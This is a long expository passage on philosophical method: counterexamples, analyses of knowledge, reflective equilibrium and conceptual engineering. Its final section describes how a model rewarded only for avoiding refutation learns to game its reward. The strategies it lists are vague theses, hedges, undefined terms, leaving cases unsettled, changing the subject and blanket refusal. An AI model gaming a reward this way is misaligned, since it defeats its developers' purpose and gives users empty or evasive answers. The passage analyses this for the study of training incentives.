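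An informative definition can also include a condition that false beliefs meet automatically. For example, we could rewrite Sosa's account to require a true belief and add that if the belief is true, it is true because of the believer's skill. The condition "not a Gettier case" has the same logical form, but it is uninformative because we cannot tell whether something is a Gettier case, as we have defined the term, until we have decided whether the person knows.

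We could instead define a Gettier case as one in which good luck cancels out bad luck. This would give the definition some content, but also expose it to counterexamples. Zagzebski counts Henry and the fake barns as a case of this kind, because it is bad luck that his eyesight is unreliable in that district and good luck that he is looking at a real barn. Most members of the public think that he knows. We would also have to say which kinds of luck matter. A pedestrian who happens to look up just as two cars collide is lucky to have seen it, but she knows that they collided. (Hedging a thesis until nothing could count against it is a similar way to avoid refutation, which a later section takes up.)

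### What the concept of knowledge is for

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig instead began by asking why people would want a concept of knowledge at all. He imagined a small community without one. Its members need true beliefs about their surroundings, and other people are often better placed to get them. Someone up a tree, for example, can see whether a tiger is coming. So people need to pick out good informants. A good informant on a question is likely to be right, is able and willing to share the answer, and has some sign, such as being up a tree, by which others can tell that they are likely to be right.

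The concept of a good informant is not yet our concept of knowledge. A thief knows where he buried the money, but he is a terrible informant. Craig's explanation is that people also look for informants for future use and recommend them to others, who may have different needs, more to lose from a mistake, or better ways of getting the thief to talk. So it is useful to have a concept that does not depend on who is asking. Craig calls the change to such a concept objectivisation.

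Craig's account explains why the justified true belief analysis of knowledge is nearly right. Good informants give true answers, they usually believe what they tell us, and the signs we recognise them by are usually good reasons for trusting their beliefs. But these are features of typical informants, and Craig does not expect them to hold in every possible case.

It also suggests that people disagree about Henry because he is a good informant for some purposes but not others. He will answer correctly if you point at the real barn and ask him what it is, but he will get the number badly wrong if you ask him to count the barns in the district.

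Craig's story is hypothetical, and he tests it by whether it leads to a concept like ours, so one worry is that several concepts could have met the same need. A community that picked out informants by whether they had safe beliefs might do about as well as one that used Sosa's account. We also use the word "know" for purposes other than picking out informants, and these may have shaped the concept too. For example, we blame someone more if he knew that the gun was loaded, and we stop checking the oven once we know that it is off.

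### Many conclusions from few patterns

Philip Kitcher's theory of explanation suggests another thing we could want from an analysis. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), he argued that scientists explain the world by using a few patterns of argument again and again to derive many conclusions. A physicist works out the forces on an object, divides by its mass to get its acceleration, and calculates how it will move. She can use the same steps for an apple, a pendulum and the Moon, filling in different details each time.

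Counting conclusions and patterns is not enough, because we could derive every truth from the single pattern "God wants it to be the case that P; whatever God wants is the case; therefore P" by putting any truth in place of P. Kitcher therefore also requires patterns to be stringent, meaning that they must restrict what we can fill in. Given the Moon's mass and the forces on it, a physicist cannot derive whatever motion she likes. "Not a Gettier case" is more like the pattern about God, since we can always fill it in to match whatever verdict we have reached.

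Kitcher also uses unification to explain why explanations run in one direction. We can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height and the angle of the sun, or the height from the shadow and the angle, but he thinks only the first calculation is explanatory. We already explain the sizes of things by how they came to be that size. This also works for towers in the dark, which have no shadows, so explaining heights by shadows would add a pattern without adding conclusions. Similarly, someone could argue that honesty comes before the gods' love of it, because honesty also explains why people trust one another. But Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. We can use the same pattern to calculate where the Moon will be next year and where it was last year, and nobody thinks its position today explains its position last year. So unification does not seem to account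 for every case of explanatory order.

Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) unifies in this way while leaving knowledge unanalysed. Instead of explaining knowledge by something more basic, he uses it to explain other things. Two of his principles are that a person's evidence consists of exactly what she knows, and that people should assert only what they know. He can derive several results from them:

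- I have watched a film of balls being drawn from a bag, and every ball so far was red. I conclude, justifiably and correctly, that the next ball was red too. It still seems compatible with my evidence that the next one was black, but not that the first one was black. According to Williamson, this is because I know that the first ball was red but do not know that the next one was.
- You have one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, and nobody has announced the result. It would be wrong for me to tell you flatly that your ticket lost, even if it did. I have excellent reason to believe it, but I do not know it.
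- "It is raining and I don't know that it is raining" is a very odd thing to assert, although it could easily be true. To assert it properly, I would have to know both halves. But if I know the first half, the second half is false.

None of these derivations needs a definition of knowledge, but we can use them to test one by putting it in place of "know". With the justified true belief (JTB) analysis, the third derivation still works but the first two fail. I have a justified true belief that the next ball was red and another that your ticket lost, so the first would be part of my evidence and I could properly assert the second.

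Jennifer Lackey has challenged Williamson's rule about assertion with the example of a creationist teacher. The teacher recognises that the scientific evidence supports evolution, and she teaches her pupils that humans evolved, but her faith prevents her from believing it. She doesn't know that humans evolved, because she doesn't believe it, yet there seems to be nothing wrong with what she tells them. A defender of the rule could reply that she is passing on what scientists know, or that she breaks the rule for a good reason. The second reply is available for almost any counterexample, so it would be better not to rely on it often.

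Even if Williamson's principles are right, they describe what knowledge does without explaining why some true beliefs are knowledge and others are not. He accepts this, since every explanation has to start somewhere.

### Whether explaining more is a sign of truth

Bas van Fraassen would say that none of this is a reason to believe a theory. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, and thinks that what makes an answer good depends on the interests of the person asking. In a story he tells, a man built a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a particular terrace, so the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. On his view, scientists have good reason to prefer theories that answer their questions, but the reason is practical, like the reason for preferring a microscope that is easy to carry.

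He also points out that more informative theories are riskier. A theory cannot be more probable than any of its parts. For example, "Knowledge is apt belief, and people should assert only what they know" cannot be more probable than "Knowledge is apt belief", because the first is true only if the second is.

Philosophers usually compare rival theories, and seldom have to choose between a theory and a part of it. Suppose that two rivals fit the same verdicts about knowledge. One also implies five facts about evidence and assertion that we have checked separately, while the other gives each fact an independent chance of one in two. The five facts then favour the first theory by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. The more unified theory has this advantage because it predicts the facts better, and the ratio doesn't increase further if its derivations are satisfying. We also have to reduce the ratio if the theorist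 chose her principles to fit those five facts, as philosophers chose the fourth condition of the no-false-premises account to fit Gettier's cases.

Fine and Williamson agree that the best evidence for a framework is that it proves useful elsewhere. Fine compares this to the atomic theory of gases, which scientists accepted gradually because it worked and the alternatives did not. A follower of van Fraassen could reply that usefulness gives us a reason to use a theory but not a reason to believe it. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, which is strictly speaking false but very nearly true at the speeds and sizes that matter for bridges. Approximate truth in the cases where a theory works may be the most we should infer from its usefulness.

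### Subjects that may not be unified

W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that morality cannot be derived from a single principle. He listed several basic duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs, to repay kindness, to distribute good things fairly, to help others, to improve oneself and not to do harm. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that we should fulfil each one unless a weightier one conflicts with it. He gave no general rule for deciding which is weightier, because he thought we have to judge each case.

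In one of his arguments, Ross supposes that keeping a promise to one person would do her 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for somebody else. If our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, we should break the promise. He thought it obvious that we should not.

By Kitcher's standard, Ross's theory is less unified than utilitarianism, which derives every duty from one pattern. If Ross is right, the more unified theory is false. So we can't take unification as a sign of truth unless we have some reason to think the subject is unified.

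Brad Hooker has tried to unify morality without giving up Ross's verdicts. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, and that these include rules much like Ross's duties. Suppose the two theories agreed in every possible case. Ross would still say that promises bind us in themselves, and Hooker would say that they bind us because of the good the rule does. As in the dispute about piety, no case could settle their disagreement.

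Fine shares some of Ross's caution. He says in the debate that Newton succeeded by ignoring complications, but that nobody could have known beforehand that this would work. He thinks philosophers are not ready for big theories and should build up from particular intuitions. Williamson answers that logic already has very general theories that are very good. He adds that every scientific theory faces unexplained results, and that it helps to have researchers who are more committed to their theories than the evidence warrants, because they explore what each theory can do. He includes himself and Fine among these researchers.

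It is unclear how unified knowledge is. Williamson's derivations suggest that evidence and assertion have something in common, but on Craig's account it is unsurprising that a concept with several uses does not apply neatly in borderline cases.

### Weighing more than cases

Philosophers often deal with such conflicts by looking for a reflective equilibrium, a state in which their judgements about cases fit the principles meant to account for them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, and they repeat this until no conflicts remain. The idea comes from Goodman, and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

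Narrow reflective equilibrium adjusts only verdicts and principles, while wide reflective equilibrium also includes background theories. Norman Daniels set out the wide method in a 1979 paper on ethics, where the background theories include theories of what people are like and of what morality does for a society. For knowledge, we could include Williamson's principles about evidence and assertion, Craig's account of what the concept is for, and psychologists' findings about how people judge cases. Williamson thinks that our evidence in philosophy includes everything we know, not just what we learn from thought experiments.

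The method can help with Sartwell's proposal that knowledge is merely true belief, which counts William's lucky guess as knowledge. Even if we set aside the verdict on William, we can test the proposal against background theories. If evidence is knowledge, the proposal implies that William's hunch was part of his evidence and that he could have used it to rule out heads. If knowledge marks out good informants, it implies that he was a good person to ask about the coin. Both results seem wrong. So Sartwell has to reject both theories as well as the verdict that William doesn't know, and his analysis no longer looks like an easy way to gain simplicity.

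Daniels adds that background theories must have some support besides the verdicts they are supposed to help us judge. If our only reason to think that evidence requires knowledge were that lucky guesses aren't knowledge, we would be counting the same verdict twice. The red-ball example partly avoids this, because it starts from a judgement about what is compatible with someone's evidence.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that people can be in equilibrium and still reason badly. Many gamblers think that black is due after a long run of red. They may also accept this when it is stated as a general rule, and the rule then fits their judgements perfectly. Wide equilibrium offers some protection, since a gambler who also learned probability theory would have to give up the rule.

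The objection that there may be many equilibria is harder to answer. One philosopher is more confident that evidence is knowledge than that Sartwell's account, the simplest analysis, is right, so she rejects his account. Another is more confident in Sartwell's account, so he keeps it and decides that evidence requires something more than knowledge. Both have considered everything and have no conflicts left to resolve. The extra evidence eliminates many combinations of theories, but it may leave more than one.

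### Whether a correct description is enough

A philosopher could reply that she set out only to describe the concept of knowledge correctly, not to explain knowledge, and that an analysis with the right extension describes it correctly. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophers should describe how we use words and stop trying to explain it.

Describing something correctly without explaining it can be worthwhile. Fine recalls working in Edinburgh in the early 1970s with researchers who tried and failed to work out from first principles which patterns of sound make up speech. Pattern recognition techniques can now identify them, although we don't understand the underlying principles. An equally successful definition of knowledge would let us settle the dispute about Henry, and it would be strange to complain that it was not illuminating.

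But this defence does not cover every definition with the right extension, because a description has to be usable by someone who does not yet have the answer. We could not use "justified true belief that is not a Gettier case" to find out whether Henry knows, because we would need to know whether he does before we could apply it. The analysis that appeals to an infallible judge of knowledge has the same defect unless we can find the judge.

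Whether a description is enough also depends on what we want it for. Someone who only needs to pick out triangles can count either sides or angles. Euthyphro has to decide whether to prosecute his father, and people who care about piety disagree with him. Even if all the gods love exactly the pious acts, he cannot ask them, so he needs to know which features of the prosecution would make them love or hate it. Socrates wanted a standard for judging actions, and Euthyphro's definition provides one only for someone who already knows what all the gods love.

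## When a concept should be replaced instead of analysed

A definition can fit every possible case, and even explain why the cases belong together, without giving us any reason to use the concept. Suppose that people in the seventeenth century used "witch" to mean exactly a person who has gained magical powers through a pact with the devil. That definition would be completely accurate, but a court would still be wrong to try anybody for witchcraft. Some philosophers ask which concepts we ought to have and try to improve or replace the ones we've got, which they call conceptual engineering.

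### Fish without whales

Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) gives the best-known account of how to replace a concept, a method he called explication. One of his examples was "fish". The word once meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so it applied to whales. Zoologists found that such animals have little else in common, but that those that are also cold-blooded vertebrates with gills throughout life share many other properties. A concept that covers only these animals therefore supports many more generalisations. Carnap called the new concept Piscis.

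Whales would refute the definition of Piscis if we offered it as an analysis of the old concept, which applied to them. They are not an objection to Piscis as a replacement, since the zoologists left them out on purpose.

Carnap set out four criteria for a good replacement:

1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases in which they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
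2. Exactness: the rules for using it are more precise than before.
3. Fruitfulness: it lets us make many general statements, such as scientific laws or, in logic and mathematics, theorems.
4. Simplicity: it is no more complicated than it needs to be.

Carnap preferred the concept Piscis to the old concept of fish because Piscis is more exact and much more fruitful, even though the old concept is trivially the most similar to itself and "lives in water" is simpler than the definition of Piscis. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, argues that exactness matters mainly because precise concepts tend to be more fruitful. Simplicity matters only for choosing between candidates that do equally well otherwise.

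A replacement concept can also overrule people's verdicts. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in iced water for a minute, then put both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading. We trust the thermometer, although our verdicts about what feels warmer would refute any analysis of "feels warmer" as "has a higher temperature".

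One could object that the zoologists didn't replace the concept of fish. If Weatherson is right that people who called whales fish were mistaken about whales, the zoologists discovered what the word had meant all along. It is harder to say that astronomers did the same for "planet".

### Twelve planets or eight

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats the 2006 definition of "planet" as a standard example of explication. Astronomers had been finding more bodies like Pluto orbiting the Sun, and they had no agreed definition that settled which of them were planets. On 16 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU 2006) published a draft definition that would have given the solar system twelve planets: the eight that everyone accepts, three "plutons" including Pluto, and Ceres, which most people thought of as an asteroid.

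Eight days later its members adopted a different definition. According to the IAU (2006), a planet is a body that

1. orbits the Sun,
2. is heavy enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto does not meet the third condition. It became a "dwarf planet", which in spite of the name is not a kind of planet.

Both proposals conflicted with what most people would have said in 2005, the first by counting Ceres as a planet and the second by excluding Pluto. The astronomers knew this and were not trying to find out what "planet" had meant. The IAU's stated reason for redefining the word was that names should reflect current understanding.

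### What we want a concept to do

Carnap's purposes in replacing concepts were theoretical, but Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, also allows social and political ones. In a 2000 paper, she asked not only what gender and race are but what we want them to be, and she later called this kind of inquiry ameliorative. Her proposal for gender is, roughly, that a woman is someone whom society subordinates because it takes her body as evidence of a female role in reproduction. If this were an analysis of the ordinary concept, a queen whom nobody subordinates would be a counterexample. Haslanger can accept that her definition excludes the queen, because she wants a concept that picks out the people who suffer a certain injustice.

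Kevin Scharp has a different reason for replacing a concept. He argues in *Replacing Truth* (2013) that our concept of truth is inconsistent. He explains what he means with an invented word, "rable". Tables are rables, and red things are not rables. The word works well enough until somebody asks about a red table. Scharp thinks that our concept of truth likewise includes two rules that can conflict:

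- If a sentence is true, then things are as it describes.
- If things are as a sentence describes, then it is true.

Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then by the first rule L is not true. So L is not true. But that is what L states, so by the second rule L is true.

Scharp would replace truth with two concepts. Descending truth obeys the first rule and ascending truth obeys the second. Let M be "M is not descending true". By the first rule, M is not descending true, so by the second it is ascending true. This is consistent because a sentence can have one kind of truth without the other. The two coincide for ordinary sentences such as "snow is white", so we can go on saying "true" in daily life. Scharp compares this to relativity, which replaced Newton's concept of mass with two that are almost equal at everyday speeds.

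Many logicians would rather keep one concept and limit the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* mentions that on Alfred Tarski's explication of truth, a sentence like L may turn out not to be properly formed. Someone who shares Williamson's view of heuristics could say that one of the rules is only a good rule of thumb. On that view, the concept is consistent and we misjudge L. Scharp has to show that both rules belong to the concept, which is harder than showing that they conflict.

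### What a refutation signal compares

Counterexamples test a proposed analysis, A, against the concept people already have, K. If A is K itself, the two cannot differ, so any existing concept passes every such test, whether it is "witch" or "triangle".

If A improves on K, rather than just stating it more clearly, it must differ from K in some cases, and each of these is a counterexample. The counterexamples to Piscis include about ninety species of whales, dolphins and porpoises, as well as every shrimp and jellyfish. Someone who cared only about avoiding counterexamples would have kept "animal that lives in water".

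A refuter could use whales as a counterexample to that definition because judges now agree that whales are not fish. This agreement came about because zoologists compared the animals' bodies and other people gradually adopted their concept, not because anyone searched for counterexamples. The signal then switched from favouring the old definition to favouring the new one.

If Scharp is right about truth, every consistent definition of it fails. The definition must either count L as true or not, and a judge who accepts both rules can object to either answer. Philosophers would see one definition after another refuted, but they would also see this if truth were a good concept that is hard to analyse. The failures might lead a philosopher to suspect that something is wrong with the concept, but she would need an argument like Scharp's to show it.

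### How a replacement can fail

A counterexample to a replacement is a case where the replacement fails to do what it was proposed to do. This is clearest in mathematics. Order matters in an ordered pair, such as a pair of map coordinates, so (2, 5) and (5, 2) are different places. W. V. Quine pointed out in *Word and Object* (1960) that any definition of an ordered pair will do if it makes (x, y) and (z, w) the same pair only when x = z and y = w, so we do not need to know what an ordered pair really is.

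Defining (x, y) as the set {x, y} fails because sets have no order, so (2, 5) and (5, 2) would be the same pair. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition, {{x}, {x, y}}, succeeds because we can always recover x and y from it. x is the only thing that belongs to every member of the set, and y is whatever else appears, or x again if nothing else does.

This proves that Kuratowski's definition is adequate, whereas no number of favourable cases could prove that an analysis is. Norbert Wiener had earlier proposed {{{x}, ∅}, {{y}}}, where ∅ is the set with no members, and this works too. The two definitions give a pair different members, but the difference is harmless because no use of pairs depends on what their members are.

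Few purposes are definite enough for us to check a replacement concept against every criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a replacement "adequate on probation" when it has met every criterion that anyone has managed to check but others remain undecided. Such a replacement is in much the same position as an analysis that has survived counterexamples so far, except that it is judged against a purpose instead of an existing concept.

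Piscis, as Carnap describes it, seems to fail for the axolotl, a salamander that lives in water and normally keeps its gills for life. Since the axolotl is also a cold-blooded vertebrate, it counts as piscis. A zoologist need not care whether ordinary people call it a fish. She would object that it has legs and lungs and resembles other salamanders in most respects, so many general statements about fish are false of it.

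The definition of "planet" met a similar complaint on the day of the vote. Cowing (2006), in *Earth and Jupiter Join Pluto as Non-Planets*, reported a planetary scientist's objection that the wording also excludes Earth and Jupiter. Asteroids cross Earth's path, and thousands of them share Jupiter's orbit, so neither planet has strictly cleared its neighbourhood. The definition could still serve its purpose if the condition were reworded, because there is a real difference between Earth and Pluto, even if "cleared" describes it badly. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated in the same year that Earth has about 1.7 million times the mass of everything else in its zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of everything else in its zone.

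Katharine Jenkins made an objection of this kind in 2016 when she pointed out that Haslanger's definition leaves out trans women whom other people do not take to be female. Rather than appealing to how people use the word "woman", she argued that a concept meant to serve feminism ought to include trans women, so Haslanger's proposal falls short by its own standard. This objection is stronger than the example of the queen, at least for anyone who agrees with Jenkins about what feminism requires.

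### What verdicts on cases can still do

The philosophers David Plunkett and Herman Cappelen, who work on conceptual engineering, have suggested that asking whether something falls under a concept can at best reveal the concept we already have. Verdicts about imagined cases may therefore seem to have no role in deciding whether to replace it.

Andow (2020) disagrees in *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*. He thinks we can treat a verdict as evidence of what we want a concept to do. To show that this is a natural reading of what philosophers write, he took one case from each of fourteen articles in two recent journal issues. In one, Tom sprinkles crushed peanuts on his neighbour's dinner every week, wrongly believing that the neighbour has a deadly allergy. The neighbour enjoys the food more as a result. The article's author holds that Tom is still cruel. The usual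 reading is that cruelty does not require harm, whereas on Andow's reading the verdict shows that we want a concept of cruelty that applies to people like Tom.

Andow's reading also explains why philosophers give reasons for verdicts that are supposed to be obvious. Keith Lehrer imagined a Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he has no idea that it is there. Lehrer says that Truetemp does not know the temperature, because to know something one must have some way of knowing that the information is correct. A conceptual engineer can learn from this reason that we want more from a knower than accurate information. A refutation signal would leave her with only the verdict, which shows only that the concept should exclude Truetemp.

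All fourteen cases fit the usual reading as well, so they don't show that Andow's is better. He prefers his because it avoids some standard objections to the idea that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. He claims only that it is a good way to understand what philosophers do, whether or not they realise they are doing it, and not that they ought to do it.

Even if he is right, verdicts can show what people want from a concept but not whether a concept will provide it. Zoologists in 1700 might have wanted a concept that allowed many general statements about animals. They had to study the internal anatomy of whales to learn that this concept should exclude whales, because they could not have learned it from their own verdicts.

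### Whether replacement changes the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that someone who answers a philosophical question by laying down rules for a new scientific concept has only managed "to change the subject". He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. He added that scientific concepts could not replace ordinary ones in the kitchen or the law courts.

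One objection to replacing a concept is that the new concept differs from the old one, so it cannot answer a question about the old one. This is one half of the paradox of analysis. Carnap accepted that the concepts differ but denied that this was a defect. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a machine made for cutting them, and nobody accuses him of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife.

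But some people have trouble with the ordinary concept, and a more precise replacement won't help them. Justus replies that such a person probably doesn't understand the ordinary word and should look it up. That is too quick, because someone who worries that she can't know she isn't dreaming understands "know" perfectly well, and a dictionary won't help her.

Carnap's better answer was that many such puzzles arise only because ordinary words are vague or confused, and disappear once we use better ones. That may be true of the puzzle about the man who loses his hairs one at a time. But it has to be shown for each puzzle, which requires knowing what the old concept was like and how it produced the puzzle. Strawson insisted on this, and Carnap himself said that we should clarify the old concept before replacing it. So even a philosopher who plans to replace a concept has some use for analysis.

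Cappelen replies differently in *Fixing Language* (2018), arguing that a word's extension can change without a change of subject. If a school coach and a professional coach both call a player tall, we can truthfully report that they both said she was tall, although the word covers different people in the two settings. If so, someone who proposes a slightly different extension for "planet" may still be talking about planets. Cappelen offers no formula for how much an extension can change before the subject changes too.

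Other philosophers say that the subject stays the same as long as the new concept serves the same purpose as the old one. Cappelen doubts that most concepts have a purpose in this sense. The concept of salmon may have no purpose beyond letting us think and talk about salmon.

Changing the subject is also sometimes fine. Chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, a log contains, and began asking how much oxygen it uses as it burns. Nobody thinks they should have kept to the first question. But suppose a jury has to decide whether a man who robbed a bank under threat acted freely, and a philosopher suggests that "freely" should mean "without physical restraint". The man acted freely by that definition, but the jury still doesn't know whether to blame him, which is why it asked. Strawson's objection succeeds when the new concept doesn't help with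 whatever made the old question matter.

### Who decides what a concept is for

In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, which the law required sellers to have inspected. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish. The jury decided that they were fish under the law, and the legislature soon rewrote the law to exclude whale oil. Zoologists had good reasons for their concept of fish, but those were not reasons to inspect some oils and not others.

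Scientists mostly decide the purposes of their own science, though even among them the decision can be close. More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the 2006 meeting of the International Astronomical Union (IAU), and 411 votes were cast on whether to make Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects. A proposed name for the class, "plutonian objects", lost by 183 votes to 186. Ekers (2006), then the IAU's president, noted in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* that no law can enforce the IAU's decisions, and schools that stopped teaching nine planets chose to follow the astronomers.

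According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap thought that a philosopher's task is more like an architect's than a scientist's, since the question is how we want things to be. An architect works for a client, but it is much less clear whose aims should guide the design of a concept such as woman, which affects everyone and which people want for conflicting purposes. Someone who does not share Haslanger's aims has no reason to accept her definition, and may not regard Jenkins's objection as a counterexample.

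Andow discusses a dilemma about the standards for a good concept. If they are only one philosopher's preferences, meeting them hardly seems worth the trouble. If they are objective and independent of what anyone wants, it is unclear why our intuitions should be any guide to them. He suggests there may be something in between, such as preferences that people generally share, or the needs of a particular group or field of research.

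When purposes differ, we can often keep more than one replacement. Brun (2026) studies how a single task of explication can have several solutions. Justus gives an example from ecology, where scientists have replaced the old idea of a "balance of nature" in two ways:

- On one definition, a community of species in equilibrium is stable if a small enough disturbance will never push it further from equilibrium than any limit we choose. This fits into a powerful mathematical theory, but it is nearly impossible to check in a real meadow, where we would have to watch indefinitely and hope that nothing else disturbed it.
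- On the other, we measure the community's total mass over time and divide the average by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much it varies. A meadow that averages 300 grams per square metre with a standard deviation of 60 has a stability of 5. This is easy to measure, but it leaves out how the meadow responds to disturbance.

Ecologists can use each definition where it works, so they do not have to refute either. A court cannot do the same with "fish oil" because it has to decide whether a particular barrel needs inspecting.

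### Whether usefulness protects every theory

The appeal to usefulness may look like an excuse anyone could make. Brun (2016) counts justified-true-belief (JTB) accounts among the explications of knowledge, so a defender of JTB could say that Smith and his ten coins are no more an objection to her account than whales are to Piscis. Someone who defined a game as an activity done for fun could likewise dismiss the stressed poker professional by claiming to propose a better concept of a game.

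She would then have to say what her replacement concept is better for. Suppose she says that psychologists will discover more about activities that people do for fun than about games in the ordinary sense. This might be true, but it could easily be false, and clever arguments about poker won't settle it. She no longer has to describe the ordinary concept correctly, but she now has to show that her replacement is more useful for the purpose she has named.

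She can also avoid the new test if nobody holds her to a purpose. She could wait to see what her definition is good for and then say that this was the aim. She could write the purpose into the definition, and say that a game is whatever activity psychologists will find it most fruitful to group together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns about a version of this trick, in which someone turns the criteria of success into axioms, so that the new concept meets them automatically. She could also claim that her concept is fruitful because it appears in many general statements. But every concept does, because we can make trivial changes to one general statement to produce as many others as we like, and Carnap never explained how to count them.

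A proposed replacement is therefore protected from refutation only when its purpose is vague or the proposer is free to change it. If she states the purpose in advance, in terms others can check, her theory is as open to refutation as any analysis. It can also fail later, when people's purposes change. Justus points out that Carnap's example is out of date, because biologists now classify animals mainly by descent. Many biologists want each group to contain all the descendants of a common ancestor. Since lungfish are more closely related to whales than to salmon, any such group that includes both salmon and lungfish must also include whales.

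## What a system rewarded only for avoiding refutation would assert

A philosopher can avoid refutation by repeatedly changing what her concept is for, but other philosophers will eventually stop taking her seriously. A proposer model rewarded only for avoiding refutation faces no such penalty. It earns 0 if the refuter finds a counterexample that the judge accepts, and 1 otherwise. Training will make the model more likely to produce whatever survives, whether a thesis survives because it is right or because nobody can tell what would count against it.

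Training can make a model favor vague answers without the model intending to be vague. In one common method, a developer has the model write several answers to the same question, then adjusts it so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a proposer writes eight analyses of knowledge. Six make definite claims, and the refuter defeats five of them. The other two are too vague to defeat. If each undefeated answer scores 1 and each defeated answer scores 0, the average is 0.375. Training then makes both vague answers more likely, but only one of the six definite ones.

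A correct and informative analysis would receive the same reward as a vague one. But a vague one is easy to write, while nobody seems to have found a correct and informative analysis of knowledge in the sixty years since Gettier's paper.

### Content against survival

The content of a thesis is how much it rules out. Compare three claims:

1. Knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's skill.
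2. Nobody knows a falsehood.
3. Whoever knows something knows it.

The first claim entails the second, and the third would be true whatever knowledge was. Each claim rules out less than the one before it and is less likely to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises his view that a theory's probability and its informative content vary inversely. He concluded that scientists can't be aiming at high probability, because if they were, he wrote, they should "say as little as possible" and preferably state only tautologies, like the third claim here. A proposer rewarded only for avoiding refutation does have a reason to say as little as possible.

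A developer could notice the difference without waiting for the refuter. *Empirical content of theories in judgment and decision making* (2011) points out that we can assess a theory's content by logic alone, even if no one has tested the theory.

Comparing the three claims above, each of which implies the next, is much easier than giving every thesis a number. In the example with ten yes-or-no features and 1,024 kinds of case, the claim that knowledge requires truth, belief and justification settles 896 kinds, so it scores 0.875 if we measure content by the share of kinds settled. But most epistemologists already accept this claim, and the 128 kinds it leaves open are the ones they argue about. Popper also considered how much a statement adds to what we already know, and by that measure the claim has hardly any content for an epistemologist.

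### How to make a thesis hard to refute

The simplest way to avoid refutation is to assert nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If the judge counts that answer as unrefuted, the model gets the full reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that handle images as well as text, which learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests when the reward was lopsided.

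A proposer that has to assert something can protect its thesis by adding "other things being equal", as in "Other things being equal, a justified true belief is knowledge." If the refuter cites Gettier's case of Smith and the ten coins, the proposer can reply that other things were not equal, because Smith was lucky. Economists also use the phrase when they say that, other things being equal, people buy less coffee when the price rises, but they can list the other things in advance, such as people's incomes and the price of tea. The phrase removes a thesis's content only if the proposer can add to the list after hearing each case.

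An undefined term can also protect an analysis from counterexamples. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we act intentionally when our beliefs and desires cause what we do. He then imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused him to drop the man, but he did not do it intentionally. Davidson answered that beliefs and desires must cause the action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is. No further story about climbers can refute the amended account, since the belief and desire in any such story may not have caused the action in the right way.

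Davidson acknowledged the gap left by "in the right way", and other philosophers have tried to fill it. A proposer rewarded only for surviving counterexamples has no incentive to try, because it gets the same reward for the vague phrase as for a definite condition, and a definite condition could have counterexamples.

Ordinary vague words can also protect a thesis. One definition of a neighbour in Drucker and Mahowald's study required "close proximity". The refuter offered as a counterexample a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away. The judges rejected this because two miles can count as close. They may have been right, since "neighbour" seems to be vague in the same way. But if the definition had required neighbours to live within a mile of each other, the same family would have refuted it.

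A proposer can also decline to decide some cases. An analysis that gives no result in unusual circumstances cannot have a counterexample there. This is sometimes reasonable. Nobody should have to state the exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. But suppose a proposer has a 95% chance of being right about each of the 1,024 kinds of case, independently of the others, and the refuter finds every mistake. An analysis that settles all of them will practically never survive, while one that settles a single kind survives 95% of the time. Even if we multiply the reward by the number of kinds settled, the proposer does best by settling 19 or 20 of them, which is under 2% of the total. (Real mistakes are not independent, since a good principle gets many kinds of case right at once. A proposer with such a principle could afford to settle far more.)

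Length protects a definition from refutation in a different way, because a long definition can be definite and rule out a great deal. But the refuter has to construct a case that meets every condition, and the judge has to check it. If she checks each condition correctly 97% of the time and her errors are independent, she will get all twenty conditions of a definition right only about 54% of the time. A judge who rejects counterexamples she can't follow will let many bad definitions through.

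Finally, a proposer can avoid refutation by changing the subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early version of a model trained to state facts accurately. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many true statements about immigration law. In a later comparison, they rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that a checker could support. The number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts were irrelevant. When they also rewarded relevance, the preference rate rose to 54.4%.

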